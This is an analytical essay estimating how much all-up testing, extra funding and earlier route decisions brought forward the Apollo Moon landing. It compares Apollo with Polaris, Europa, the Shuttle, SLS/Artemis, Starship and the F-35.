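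Von Braun made the strongest claim, that without all-up testing the first landing could not have come "as early as 1969". The Independent's obituary of Mueller repeats this and credits it to "a Nasa history", but the sentence is von Braun's, so it is not a second opinion. He assumed that without all-up testing, the ten uncrewed flights described earlier would be followed by a gradual approach to the Moon, with the landing on about the seventeenth Saturn V, whereas NASA landed with the sixth.

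Bilstein counted the flights NASA avoided by not adding stages one at a time. Most of von Braun's saving came from putting a crew on the rocket sooner.

### When the parts reached the Cape

The time NASA saved by flying all the stages together depends on which part arrived last. Mueller's order listed the latest acceptable delivery dates for AS-501, assuming a launch in January 1967. The table compares these dates with the arrival dates given in *Apollo 4*.

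| Part of AS-501 | Latest acceptable delivery | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third stage | June 1966 | 14 August 1966 | about 1½ months |
| First stage | June 1966 | 12 September 1966 | about 2½ months |
| Spacecraft | May 1966 | 24 December 1966 | almost 7 months |
| Second stage | June 1966 | 21 January 1967 | almost 7 months |

The second stage arrived last, and *Apollo 4* calls it the pacing item. But the spacecraft arrived only four weeks earlier and was just as late against Mueller's schedule. According to NASA, the spacecraft was late partly because a fuel tank in its original service module had ruptured in October. Workers had to substitute a module meant for a later flight.

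In the timing model described earlier, with a four-month flight cycle, a four-flight stepwise series ends on 21 January 1968 and a single all-up flight ends on 21 May 1967. All-up testing saves two cycles, or eight months, because the second stage arrived just over one cycle (four months and nine days) after the first.

A part that had reached the Cape was not necessarily ready to fly, though. NASA finished stacking the rocket on 25 February 1967, but by then the launch team had removed the spacecraft for inspection because of the Apollo 1 fire. Inspectors found 1,407 discrepancies in its wiring, and it did not rejoin the rocket until 20 June. The second stage came out of the stack for its weld inspection in late May and was back by mid-June. That inspection probably delayed the launch little, if at all, because the spacecraft wasn't ready either. From February to June, the spacecraft held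 up the launch at least as much as the second stage did.

If both parts became ready in mid-June, the all-up flight in the model ends around 20 October, about three weeks before the actual launch. The saving is still eight months, but it would be smaller if NASA could have flown the second stage while the spacecraft was being rewired.

### Could NASA have used the waiting time?

The first stage was at the Cape for 14 months before it flew. A supporter of stepwise testing could argue that NASA should have launched it during that time with dummy upper stages, to learn from the flight.

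NASA might also have needed fewer than four steps. The third stage had flown on three Saturn IBs in 1966, and two of those flights had tested the command module's heat shield. A sensible stepwise plan could have flown the first stage alone, then the first two stages, then the complete vehicle. The next table, calculated for this report, shows how much earlier the first full flight would have come with all-up testing under different assumptions.

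| Earliest dates for using each part | Saving against four steps | Saving against three steps |
|---|---|---|
| No launch possible until mid-June 1967 | 12 months | 8 months |
| First stage from September 1966, second stage and spacecraft from mid-June 1967 | 8 months | 4 months |
| First stage from September 1966, second stage from January 1967, spacecraft from mid-June 1967 | 3 months | 0 months |

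The bottom row is the best case for stepwise testing, and it is rather generous. The second stage would have finished its flight on about 21 May, three days before NASA announced that it would inspect the stage for cracked welds. Inspectors returned the stage to the rocket, so it might well have survived the flight. But the next flight would have needed another second stage, which NASA would have had to inspect.

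The top row is worth considering because of problems with the launch pad. Early in the checkout of AS-501, a liquid oxygen line at the new launch complex ruptured. In mid-April 1967 engineers decided to modify the oxygen system on the pad and its mobile launcher, which put the work five weeks behind schedule. Delays to the rocket then gave them time to catch up. A first-stage flight in the winter of 1966–67 would not have had that extra time. Still, I would be surprised if the pad had prevented every launch before mid-June, so 12 months looks too high.

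The middle row, a saving of four to eight months, seems closest to what happened. The saving would be larger if each cycle took longer than Holmes had planned, and the first two Saturn V flights were almost five months apart. A five-month cycle would raise the saving to five to ten months. Rebuilding the pad for rockets of different heights could have lengthened the cycle further.

Under all-up testing, the launch team also made some use of the wait. They put a spacer, called the "spool", in place of the missing second stage, so from autumn 1966 they could stack the other stages, begin testing them together and try out the handling equipment. This gave them some of the practice that a flight with dummy stages would have given, without using up a first stage.

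### Would an earlier flight have found the vibration?

I doubt that an early first-stage flight would have revealed the lengthwise vibration seen on AS-502, even though the vibration began while the first stage was firing. A short rocket carrying water ballast would not have had the same natural frequency as the full Saturn V, and even the complete AS-501 shook only mildly. A flight with a dummy second stage of the right length, weight and stiffness would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

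Finding the vibration earlier would probably not have brought the landing forward, because NASA was waiting for the redesigned command module while it repaired the rocket. Test firings confirmed the repairs in August 1968, but no crew flew in the module until October. In NOVA's *Interview with George Mueller*, Mueller recalls that engineers dealt with the second flight's problems in about a month. Given the date of the test firings, he can only mean the diagnosis and first corrections.

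A first-stage flight would also have done nothing to expose the weak igniter lines in the upper stages.

### From the first complete flight to the landing

An eight-month delay to the first complete Saturn V would have delayed the landing by less than eight months. Mueller's board cleared the rocket to carry crews on 19 September 1968, and Apollo 8 launched on 21 December. The Saturn V schedule therefore had up to three months of slack, but probably less, because Apollo 8's rocket, AS-503, still needed work before launch.

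If every step in the rocket's development had come eight months later, including the second flight and the repair of its faults, the board would have cleared the rocket in May 1969. If the first crew had then launched at once and the later missions had kept their actual spacing, the landing would have come around 20 December 1969, five months later than it did but still within the decade. The lunar module would already have been ready for a crew, so NASA could have skipped the flight to the Moon without a lunar module, and the landing might have come in October.

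The same calculation gives a landing in August 1969 for a four-month delay to the rocket, and in April 1970 for a 12-month delay. These dates assume that nothing else went wrong.

The lunar module may also have constrained the landing date. Mueller told NOVA that NASA had originally hoped Apollo 10 could land, which would have left time for at least two attempts before the end of the decade, but its lunar module was not ready. The astronauts and flight controllers also wanted a rehearsal. Apollo 10 flew in May 1969, so a suitable lander could have allowed a landing two months earlier with the same rockets. If the rocket had been ready later, Grumman would have had more time to finish the lander, and NASA might have recovered some of the delay by dropping the rehearsal.

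Extra flights would have cost money as well as time. Three more Saturn Vs at $135 million each come to about $400 million, which fits Bilstein's "hundreds of millions", although rockets with dummy stages would have cost less. Disher and Tischler had worked with a ceiling of $3 billion a year for research and development, so $400 million was about seven weeks' spending. Taking that money from the spacecraft, for example, could have delayed the landing, though not necessarily by seven weeks, even if the test flights themselves did not.

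Bilstein adds that all-up testing imposed stronger discipline on NASA and its contractors. This is plausible, since under a stepwise plan a flight or two could go ahead with a dummy in place of a late upper stage. But North American's second stage is weak evidence of the effect, and nobody has estimated how many months the added discipline saved.

### Flying a crew sooner

Mueller's official 1963 schedule put the first crew on the seventh Saturn V. The next table shows how more uncrewed flights would have delayed the landing, assuming each extra flight added two months. Every row except the last keeps the actual sequence of four crewed Saturn V flights up to and including the landing. The last row follows von Braun's slower approach.

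| First crew on | Landing on | Extra flights | Landing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd Saturn V (actual) | 6th | 0 | July 1969 |
| 4th | 7th | 1 | September 1969 |
| 7th | 10th | 4 | March 1970 |
| 11th | 14th | 8 | November 1970 |
| 11th | 17th | 11 | May 1971 |

NASA could launch about once every two months at best. Mueller's schedule used that spacing for later flights, the launch complex was designed for six launches a year, and the four flights from Apollo 8 to Apollo 11 averaged a little over two months apart. Each launch from Apollo 9 to Apollo 11 took more than five months to prepare, so the launch centre had to work on two or three rockets at once. It could keep up that pace only if the factories kept delivering.

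One extra flight might not have delayed the landing. Gilruth had wanted the third Saturn V, AS-503, to fly without a crew, and NASA could have tried to launch it that way in autumn 1968, after the repairs passed their tests in August. The first crewed Saturn V flight would then have been in March 1969, with the lunar module, and the landing could still have come in July. NASA would have given up Apollo 8's flight to the Moon and the experience of navigating there and back.

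A longer series of uncrewed flights could not have fitted into the same gap, because the next rocket was still being prepared for March. Two extra flights at two-month intervals would have delayed the landing to November 1969, and three would have delayed it to January 1970. So von Braun was right about 1969 if NASA would otherwise have insisted on at least three more uncrewed flights.

It is hard to know whether NASA would have flown von Braun's ten flights. Even Mueller's official schedule showed six uncrewed flights. But NASA built only 15 Saturn Vs, so it could not have landed on the seventeenth without building more. As the deadline approached, any manager would have been under pressure to drop some of the uncrewed flights. Von Braun's ten flights are good evidence of what Huntsville's engineers wanted before Mueller arrived, but weaker evidence of what NASA would have done in 1968.

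Some of the reduction in Saturn V flights also had little to do with flying all its stages together. NASA's *Apollo Flight Tests* explains that engineers developed the command and service modules separately from the lunar module so that each could fly on the smaller Saturn IB. They used the Saturn V only when a mission needed its lifting power. A Saturn IB launched Apollo 7, which tested the spacecraft with a crew in low Earth orbit, a step that von Braun's older plan had assigned to the Saturn V.

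### Why the savings overlap

The eight months saved by avoiding partial flights can't be added to the eight saved by flying a crew on the third rocket instead of the seventh, because that would count some flights twice. A four-step series would have included three uncrewed flights before the first complete one, and those could have counted towards the six that the official schedule required.

With the same eight-month delay, the first complete Saturn V would have been the fourth to fly, in July 1968. If the fifth had flown in September and shown the same faults as AS-502, repairs and reviews would have lasted until about mid-March 1969. The sixth could then have flown without a crew, and the seventh with one in May. At the later missions' actual pace, the landing would again have come in December 1969. NASA would have lost about five months rather than 16, even though it tested in steps and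 waited for the seventh rocket to carry a crew.

This schedule assumes that NASA would have counted partial flights toward the rocket's record. If NASA had demanded six complete uncrewed flights after the partial ones, the delay would have been much longer. The schedule also assumes that enough rockets would have been available, which is doubtful given how late the second stages were.

All-up testing, together with the early decision to fly a crew, probably brought the landing forward by one to eight months. The low end assumes that NASA would otherwise have tested the rocket in three steps, and that most of the added time would have overlapped with delays to the spacecraft. The high end assumes that NASA would have waited for the seventh complete rocket to fly a crew. About five months seems the best single guess. NASA met its deadline by about five months, so the chance that the landing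 would otherwise have slipped into 1970 is roughly even. If von Braun's ten uncrewed flights were a firm requirement, the saving rises to 16 months or more.

The most useful missing evidence would be a Huntsville flight plan from before Mueller's order showing how many complete rockets had to fly before a crew could board. Factory records for the second to seventh Saturn Vs would show whether NASA could have launched them sooner. The launch centre's records might show when the pad could first have handled even a single live stage.

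## How far could money or earlier decisions have moved the landing?

If all-up testing saved about five months, extra money or quicker decisions in the programme's first two years might have saved at least as many. NASA's leaders estimated what some of those months would cost. In September 1962 Kennedy asked whether the landing could come in late 1966 instead of late 1967, and Webb replied in a letter of 29 October.

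### The price of a month

In the letter, which NASA has published, Webb estimated the cost of two earlier target dates. Aiming for mid-1967 would require another $427 million in the 1963 financial year, which had already begun. The money would pay for more work on the rockets, buy spacecraft hardware that NASA had put off for a year, and bring Gemini's rendezvous mission forward by nine months. Aiming for late 1966 would require a crash effort, which would cost about $1.7 billion more over two years and raise costs 10% to 15% above plan in the three years after that.

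Two weeks later David Bell, director of the Bureau of the Budget, added a cheaper option in a *Memorandum for the President*. The table compares the options with NASA's plan.

| Target for the landing | Change in fiscal 1963 | Change in fiscal 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1966 (crash effort) | $0.9 billion more | $0.8 billion more |
| Mid-1967 | $0.4 billion more | none |
| Late 1967 (NASA's plan) | none | none |
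| Late 1968 | none | $0.9 billion less |

Bringing the landing forward would cost about $71 million a month for the first six months and about $212 million a month for the next six, not counting the higher costs of later years. On Bell's figures, the extra $400 million spent in 1963 to gain the first six months would save about the same amount in 1965 and 1966, so the lunar programme would cost $15.1 billion from 1963 to 1967 either way.

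Neither Webb nor Bell thought NASA could bring the landing forward just by spending these sums. Bell warned Kennedy to expect any target date to slip by as much as a year. He also wrote that a crash effort would create enormous management problems without making an earlier landing likely enough to justify the cost, and he said NASA agreed.

Webb went further when Kennedy called his advisers together on 21 November. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, he doubted that the extra $427 million would speed up the landing much, although his own letter had offered six months for it. Seamans said that NASA could schedule the landing six months earlier, but that a crash programme in trouble could take longer to sort out than a steadier one. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, gave the example of Mercury, which NASA had expected to take 18 to 24 months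 and which took 39. A structural problem in its Atlas rocket had cost six or eight months by itself. (Apollo did better. From the date of Webb's letter, the landing took about a third longer than planned, whereas Mercury overran by at least 60%.)

Holmes disagreed, telling Kennedy, "We're money-limited right now on things we should be doing." He had some evidence. McDonnell, which was building Gemini, had cut its overtime from about 15% to 3%, and without the extra money the first crewed Gemini flight would come four months later. But Holmes admitted that an earlier Gemini would probably have little effect on Apollo's schedule, unless the long flights revealed an unexpected medical problem.

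Both men had reasons to lean the way they did. Holmes wanted the money for his own programme. Webb feared that Congress might refuse part of it after NASA had started spending, and that companies would stop worrying about costs. As one example, Webb said that Boeing planned to have 3,900 people working on the Saturn V's first stage and had offered to put 7,000 on it as soon as possible. Later events supported his example, because the first stage was not what delayed the rocket.

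The crash plan looks even less realistic in hindsight. It required the first Saturn V to fly in September 1965, the month the second stage's test structure broke apart. To meet that date, North American would have had to deliver the stage more than a year earlier than it did. More money might have exposed the welding problems sooner, but the company would still have had to solve them.

### What Congress gave

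Money made a much bigger difference in 1961. In his monograph for NASA, Seamans recalls telling a House committee that April that the agency aimed to land in 1969 or 1970. But President Eisenhower's last budget had included nothing for the Apollo spacecraft, so the target was largely unfunded. After Kennedy's speech, NASA's budget rose by 89% in one year and by 101% in the next. Without that money there would have been no landing in the 1960s, but that doesn't mean another 10% in 1963 would have brought the landing forward by much.

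For the 1964 financial year Congress gave NASA $5.1 billion, against the $6.2 billion in Webb's plan. This was close to Bell's cheapest option, which allowed $3.7 billion for the lunar programme and $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion for everything else NASA did, or $5.0 billion to $5.3 billion in all. The official target then moved to late 1968, as that option assumed. Adding Bell's allowance of up to a year for slippage gives a landing by late 1969, which was closer to the real date than Webb's late 1967 or Disher and Tischler's late 1971.

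The timing of the cut makes a year's delay to the landing seem plausible. Gemini, Apollo and the Saturn V all needed their largest sums in 1964 to meet the late-1967 target. According to *Moonport*, NASA had also scheduled 40% of the new launch complex for the 1963 financial year and 50% for 1964. Apollo Explorer reports that in spring 1964 Webb stopped telling Congress he was confident of a landing within the decade, and would say only that it was possible if everything went well.

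However, 1967 was already doubtful. Associated Press' *New tape* (2011) describes a taped conversation in which Kennedy asked Webb whether the landing might come during his second term, which would have ended in January 1969, and Webb said no. Kennedy died before Congress finished the 1964 budget, so Webb had given up on 1967 before the cut was final, though he may have expected it.

The historian Dwayne Day makes a stronger argument in NASA's *Background and Analysis*, that the lunar module ultimately set the date of the landing. He says that no lander fit to reach the surface was available until summer 1969, and that more money would probably not have changed this because basic technical problems, not a shortage of staff, slowed Grumman's designers.

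Day is probably right about extra staff, but money can also pay for developing an alternative to a difficult part in parallel, which Webb's crash plan included. NASA did this for the lander's ascent engine, but only in 1967. With more money, and the foresight to spend it there, NASA could have hired a second company years earlier. Nothing in Webb's letter suggests he had the ascent engine in mind, though.

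Mueller also stretched the smaller budget by cutting the number of flights. Holmes's schedule of October 1962, which Day describes, had 21 crewed Apollo launches by the middle of 1968. Mueller cancelled the six that were to use the Saturn I, and NASA landed on the Moon on its fifth crewed Apollo flight. Mueller ordered the changes before Congress settled the budget, and his main aim was to rescue the schedule, so the budget cut was not the only reason for them. But it made Holmes's long series of flights much harder to afford, and its main effect was probably to leave NASA little choice except a plan with fewer flights.

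Later cuts mattered less. NASA's budget peaked at $5.25 billion in the 1965 financial year and then declined. By December 1966 Webb was complaining to von Braun that the agency had no financial margin left, according to John Logsdon's essay for NASA. The following year Congress cut $517 million from NASA's $5.1 billion request, but Apollo Explorer notes that Apollo suffered little compared with some other programmes. The cuts fell more heavily on plans for what would follow Apollo.

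### The 17 months spent choosing a route

In November 1961, six months after Kennedy's speech, Wiesner warned the White House that none of the crucial hardware had got beyond the study stage. NASA had not decided how to reach the Moon, so it could not say exactly what it needed to build.

NASA had been looking mainly at other routes. Fleming's team considered only direct ascent, in which a huge rocket called Nova would send one complete spacecraft to the lunar surface. A second group, under Bruce Lundin, compared several kinds of rendezvous in June 1961 and strongly favoured assembling the spacecraft in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, argued for lunar orbit rendezvous and bypassed his superiors to write to Seamans in May and again in November. Houston accepted the idea early in 1962, and von Braun backed it on 7 June.

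NASA announced its choice on 11 July, but had to call it tentative because Wiesner objected. He and his advisers preferred to send two astronauts by direct ascent or by Earth-orbit rendezvous. The argument lasted until November but probably caused little delay. Meanwhile, companies were bidding to build the lander, and NASA chose Grumman on the day it made the route final.

NASA lost more time in the months before July 1962. It picked Grumman more than 11 months after it picked North American for the command module. Each selection took about four months once NASA was ready to begin. If NASA had chosen the route in December 1961, when it fixed the design of the Saturn V's first stage, Grumman could have started about seven months sooner. A decision in July 1961 would have let both companies start at the same time.

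Finishing the lander earlier would have brought the landing forward by less than the time saved on the lander, because the Saturn V and the command module were ready for a crew only in autumn 1968. If the lander had been ready for Apollo 8 that December, Apollo 10 could have landed in May 1969, two months before Apollo 11 did. If NASA had also skipped the rehearsal at the Moon, Apollo 9 could have landed in March, four months before Apollo 11.

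An earlier choice would also have spared North American from developing two versions of the command module. That might have saved more time, but there is no good way to estimate how much.

A quick decision could easily have been wrong, though. In summer 1961 NASA's own studies pointed to Earth-orbit rendezvous or Nova. By autumn 1962 the agency believed switching to another route would delay the landing by ten months and cost up to $3 billion more, according to *Chariots for Apollo*. Engineers would have had to develop a space tanker, learn to refuel in orbit and change the third stage to store very cold propellants for longer. Wiesner's panel denied that lunar orbit rendezvous was any faster, and NASA was defending a decision it had already made, so ten months may be too high. But even a five-month delay would have cancelled out the two to four months an early choice could have saved.

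### How long the hardware took

The next table shows how long each main part took from the choice of a contractor until it was ready for a crew. The end date is the first crewed flight for the spacecraft, and the board's decision of September 1968 for the rocket's parts.

| Part | Start | First flight | Ready for a crew | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 engine | before May 1961 | November 1967 | September 1968 | over 87 |
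| Second stage | September 1961 | November 1967 | September 1968 | 84 |
| Command module (Block II from 1962) | November 1961 | October 1968 | October 1968 | 82 |
| First stage | December 1961 | November 1967 | September 1968 | 81 |
| Lunar module | November 1962 | January 1968 | March 1969 | 76 |

These times could have been shorter, since they include the fire, North American's poor management and time spent waiting for other parts. But some of the work was unavoidable. Rocketdyne's engineers spent two years running tests to find an injector that would cure the F-1's uneven burning, and no reorganisation in Washington could have replaced that testing. It did not set the date of the landing, because other companies could build the stages in the meantime.

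Almost all of the delay built up before the Saturn V first flew. Webb's letter put that flight in April 1966, the first crew on board in June 1967 and the landing in late 1967. The first flight came 19 months late. The first crew flew on the rocket 13 months after that, compared with 14 in the plan, and the landing came about 20 months after the first flight, roughly as planned. NASA kept to those intervals partly by flying fewer missions than planned.

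This suggests roughly how early the landing could have come. If the first Saturn V had flown in January 1967, as Mueller ordered, and the remaining steps had taken as long as they did, the landing would have come in about September 1968. The lunar module's schedule leads to the same date, since its first flight was due in about March 1967 and the landing came 18 months after it actually flew. To land much earlier, NASA would have had to start the second stage sooner. It chose North American to build that stage less than four months after Kennedy's speech, so an immediate start could have brought the landing forward only to about June 1968, 85 months after the speech.

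Even June 1968 is optimistic, because it requires every part to have kept to Mueller's schedule, including the second stage with its difficult welds. A programme with much more money might have aimed for earlier dates than Mueller's, but Apollo missed his by ten months.

The last table estimates how much earlier than July 1969 the landing could have come if one thing had gone differently. The figures are rough judgements, especially those for money, which allow for the chance that extra funds would have gone to parts that were not delaying the programme.

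| Change | Part of the 98 months it affects | Landing earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| $427 million more in fiscal 1963 | first 29 | 0 to 3 months |
| Route chosen 7 to 11 months sooner | first 29 | 2 to 4 months |
| Second stage started at once in 1961 | first 29 | up to 3 months, if the other parts were also early |
| Full funding in fiscal 1964 | middle 48 | 0 to 6 months |
| Rocket and spacecraft ready on Mueller's dates | middle 48 | about 10 months |

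The gains overlap because a landing needed the rocket, the command module and the lunar module at the same time. Together they come to at most about 13 months. None of them shortens the last 20 months, when the hardware was already flying and only fewer missions or a faster pace could have made the landing earlier.

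## Have the same methods shortened other programmes?

The estimates for Apollo compare what happened with schedules that nobody followed. Other programmes also used PERT charts, flew complete vehicles on the first launch or started production before testing ended. One tried to build a rocket without central control. These programmes differ from Apollo in many ways, but they give some idea of when each method saves time.

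### Polaris and the uses of PERT

NASA took PERT, a network method for finding a project's critical path, from the Navy's programme to build Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. The Navy set up a special office for the project in late 1955, and the first submarine armed with the missiles went on patrol in November 1960. Five years was quick for a goal many people had thought impossible, and PERT became famous for it.

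Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, argued that PERT served in large part to protect the programme from outside interference. Elsewhere he says more bluntly that PERT had nothing directly to do with the missile's technical success, but that the Navy's office found the myth valuable and cultivated it. In a passage quoted by Laufer (2014), he says it didn't matter whether parts of the system worked or even existed, as long as the right people believed in them for a while. The office got the money and priority it fought for, and the auditors left it alone.

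Even if Sapolsky is right that PERT charts were useless for planning, they may have saved the Navy time. Schriever saved the Air Force months by cutting the number of officials who had to approve his missile facilities, and the charts may have brought the Navy a similar benefit. Apollo may also have gained some protection from Rudolph's control room, since Webb sent so many generals and executives to see it. But another programme would gain little by copying the charts if its funders already trusted it.

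It is harder to say what did make Polaris quick. Davies and Hobday, whom Laufer also quotes, credit "inspired leadership, good management and a shared spirit of commitment". People tend to call leadership inspired after a project has succeeded, so that explanation is hard to test. Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, defends the value of Sapolsky's book as a thorough case study. A case study can show how the Navy used PERT, but not how long Polaris would have taken without it.

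### Europe's rocket

ELDO, the European organisation behind the Europa rocket, had no central authority like the one Mueller built at NASA. Johnson traces this to the members' reasons for building the rocket. Britain offered its obsolete Blue Streak missile as the first stage, partly in the hope that France would let Britain into the Common Market. The other members wanted to learn from their neighbours' technology while protecting their own, so they gave ELDO's staff as little as possible of the data needed to make the stages fit together.

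ELDO tested in steps. The British stage was fairly mature and flew well by itself, but every flight that combined working stages failed. Mueller's complaint about stepwise testing applied here, since engineers learned nothing from the early successes about the hardest part of the job. But the stages were badly matched because nobody could force the members to share information, and all-up testing would have exposed that problem sooner without solving it.

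The members eventually dissolved ELDO and started again with the European Space Agency, which borrowed heavily from NASA's management methods. Its Ariane rocket reached orbit on its first flight in December 1979, about six years after the members approved it, although the second flight failed. Comparing ELDO with the European Space Agency is more useful than comparing Europe with the United States, because many of the same countries did much better under a different organisation. But France now led the project and paid for most of it, and European engineers had learned from years of failure, so central authority doesn't explain all of the improvement.

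### Complete rockets on the first flight

The table compares Europa with five rockets that flew with every stage live from the first launch of the complete vehicle. Success here means reaching orbit.

| Rocket | Work began | First success | Time taken | Failures before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | September 1961 | November 1967 | 6 years | 0 |
| Europa | early 1960s | never | – | every flight with several live stages |
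| Space Shuttle | January 1972 | April 1981 | 9 years | 0 |
| Falcon 1 | 2002 | September 2008 | 6 years | 3 |
| Space Launch System | November 2011 | November 2022 | 11 years | 0 |
| Starship | 2019 or earlier | September 2026 | at least 7 years | 5 |

(The starting dates are only roughly comparable. The Saturn V's is the month NASA chose a company to build the second stage, and Starship's is the year its first prototypes flew.)

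The Space Shuttle is the most extreme case, because NASA put two astronauts on its first launch. NASA had tested the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, in gliding flights, but never launched the complete Shuttle without people. The first launch still came about three years late, mainly because of trouble with the main engines and the heat-resistant tiles, which skipping an uncrewed flight could not make ready sooner.

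The Shuttle's first flight succeeded, but the vehicle was more dangerous than its early record suggested. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, counts 133 safe returns from orbit. Two other flights killed their crews, the first in 1986 after 24 successes. By the method used earlier for the Saturn V, those 24 successes are consistent with any success rate above 88%, so the failure rate could have been as high as one in every eight or nine flights.

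The Space Launch System (SLS) is the rocket for Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the Moon. It first flew in November 2022, on Artemis I, with every stage live and an uncrewed Orion spacecraft on top. The flight succeeded, but it came six years after the original target, according to the Space.com article *NASA's Artemis moon rocket will cost $6 billion more than planned*. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office attributed what was then the latest delay partly to manufacturing problems.

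NASA skipped the partial flights for the SLS but still took almost twice as long as it had with the Saturn V, even though much of the SLS design came from the Shuttle and its upper stage was modified from an existing one. In the timing model used earlier, avoiding three partial flights saves at most a year at Holmes's spacing, which is small compared with the six-year delay in the parts.

### Why NASA added a flight to Artemis

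The second SLS carried four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026, more than 40 months after the first flew. The Space Review reports that hydrogen leaked during a practice countdown earlier that year, much as it had in 2022. Workers replaced some seals, and then a helium problem forced NASA to take the rocket back to the assembly building. Long gaps between launches give engineers time to make repairs but leave launch crews with little practice.

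Artemis III was then supposed to land people on the Moon. In February 2026 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, called that plan high risk because of its "stacking of firsts". *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* lists several of them:

- the first operational use of a lander based on SpaceX's Starship
- the first refuelling of that lander in space
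- the first use of new spacesuits
- the first landing near the lunar south pole
- the first ascent from the Moon in the new lander
- the first docking of the lander with Orion in lunar orbit

If each of these six steps had a 95% chance of working, all six would work only about 74% of the time.

Two days after the panel's report, NASA (2026) announced that Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit in 2027 and practise docking with one or both of the commercial landers. The landing would move to Artemis IV in 2028. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the old plan amounted to flying Apollo 8 and "then going right to the moon" (quoted in Live Science). Apollo flew two missions between Apollo 8 and its first landing.

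Mueller removed flights from Apollo and Isaacman added one to Artemis, but both decisions could be sensible. The Artemis lander was already late when NASA added the flight. NASA had hired SpaceX in 2021 for a landing in 2024, and that date had slipped to 2028. In the timing model, a test adds no delay if it can be done while waiting for the slowest part. The safety panel thought even a landing within the next few years was "probably not achievable", so there may be plenty of time for one more test.

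The new mission will test approach and docking with Starship, but not the Starship cabin in which astronauts would live on the Moon. Smith reports that the crew will dock with a standard Starship fitted with an adapter and won't be able to go inside, though they will enter Blue Origin's lander. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) says that in October the flight was on track for mid-2027. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) says NASA will choose between the two landers after testing. NASA kept its options open in a similar way with the lunar module's ascent engine.

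NASA also decided to stop changing the rocket, and will keep the upper stage and launch pad as close as possible to the version that has flown. Amit Kshatriya, its associate administrator, said that altering the SLS for later missions was "needlessly complicated" and left too much development and production risk ahead. Isaacman wants a launch about every ten months and told reporters that launching every three years with big changes each time was "not a recipe for success", according to Scientific American.

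### Starship

SpaceX began with short flights of Starship's upper stage between 2019 and 2021. It first launched the complete rocket, with both stages live, in April 2023. An all-up test can waste the upper stage if the flight fails early, as this one did. Several engines shut down and the rocket began to spin before the stages separated, so SpaceX learned nothing about how the upper stage would perform in flight. The launch also badly damaged the pad, and the next launch came seven months later.

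Starship reached orbit on its fourteenth flight, on 28 September 2026. By the usual count, five of the 13 earlier flights had failed. Foust (2026), in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*, notes that SpaceX had intended all 13 to stay below orbit, so the date of the first orbit makes progress look slower than it was. On the fifteenth flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time.

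Starship differs from the SLS mainly in how long a failure delays the programme. Starship's first 14 flights came about three months apart on average. If each failure set SpaceX back by one average gap between flights, the five failures delayed it by about 16 months in total. A single failed SLS launch might have delayed NASA by more than three years, the time between the rocket's first and second flights. SpaceX could therefore find faults by flying, while NASA had to find nearly all of them on the ground.

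Frequent launches did not prevent setbacks when SpaceX changed the design. After four flights in a row that counted as successes, the company introduced a new version of the upper stage in January 2025. It then lost one of the new stages on each of three consecutive flights and another in a ground test. An official had hoped for as many as 25 launches that year, but SpaceX launched five times.

The Moon landing may need much more frequent launches, because the lander has to refuel in orbit. Estimates for the uncrewed practice landing range from six to 22 tanker flights. At one flight every three months, 22 flights would take more than five years. SpaceX had shortened the gap to about two months by late 2026, but 22 flights would still take almost four years at that rate. It had also not yet transferred very cold propellants between two spacecraft in orbit, and doing so matters more to the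 landing date than another success with satellites.

### Production before the end of testing

The F-35 fighter is the standard example of the risks of concurrency. It first flew in December 2006, and the Pentagon ordered the first production aircraft the following year, before most of the flight testing had been done. Faults found in later tests had to be fixed in aircraft that had already left the factory. In 2012 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of weapons buying, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice". The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until March 2024, by which time Lockheed Martin had delivered about a thousand aircraft.

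Apollo took a similar risk on a much smaller scale. When inspectors found bad welds in the Saturn V's second stage in 1967, they had only a handful of flight stages to check. Concurrency may save a similar amount of waiting time in both cases, but it is much safer for a few test vehicles than for a fleet, because the repair bill grows with every unit built before the fault appears.

Starting work on a part early also saves no time if the programme later drops the part, as happened in Artemis. In 2020 GAO found that NASA was awarding billions of dollars in contracts for later flights while it kept changing its schedules and its plans for upgrading the rocket. In 2026 NASA abandoned the planned upgrade, which companies had already spent years developing.

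The F-35 doesn't prove that concurrency usually causes delay. Schriever's Atlas also overlapped testing and production, and the Air Force had it in service about five years after he took charge. Both programmes are famous partly because their results were extreme. To measure the usual effect, researchers would need to choose a sample of weapons programmes before anyone knew how they would turn out, and record how much testing and production overlapped in each.

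### Why famous successes mislead

Ground testing is probably much of the reason complete vehicles have succeeded on their first flights. The Saturn V and Shuttle engines ran for long periods on test stands before they flew. The Soviet N1 Moon rocket also flew complete from the start, but its builders never fired the whole first stage on the ground, and all four launches failed. SpaceX also tests its engines and stages on the ground, and it has been able to replace the rockets it loses. These cases suggest that a programme should fly everything at once only if it has tested thoroughly enough to make failure unlikely or can replace a lost rocket quickly.

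Extra money seems to help less once a programme has enough to do the work. NASA's inspector general projected that the SLS rocket would cost $23.8 billion by the end of the 2025 financial year, yet the rocket was years late. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, reached orbit in about six years on far less money, though it was far smaller.

A fixed goal may matter more. Apollo and Polaris both had one, while Europa began as a way to reuse an old missile and Artemis's plans have changed repeatedly. But this section compares only about a dozen programmes, there are at least four possible explanations, and the successful programmes often had several advantages at once. Nobody can work out from so few cases how many months each advantage saved.

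Drawing lessons only from successes makes this worse. Mueller drew his confidence from the Air Force's Minuteman and Titan II missiles, which had worked. PERT spread widely after Polaris, and Sapolsky thinks this shows how readily uncertain managers adopt nearly useless techniques. Suppose that 90 of 100 large programmes use PERT, and that half of all programmes succeed whether they use it or not. Anyone who studied only the 50 successes would find PERT in about 45 of them and might well conclude that it worked, even though about 45 of the 50 failures had used it too.

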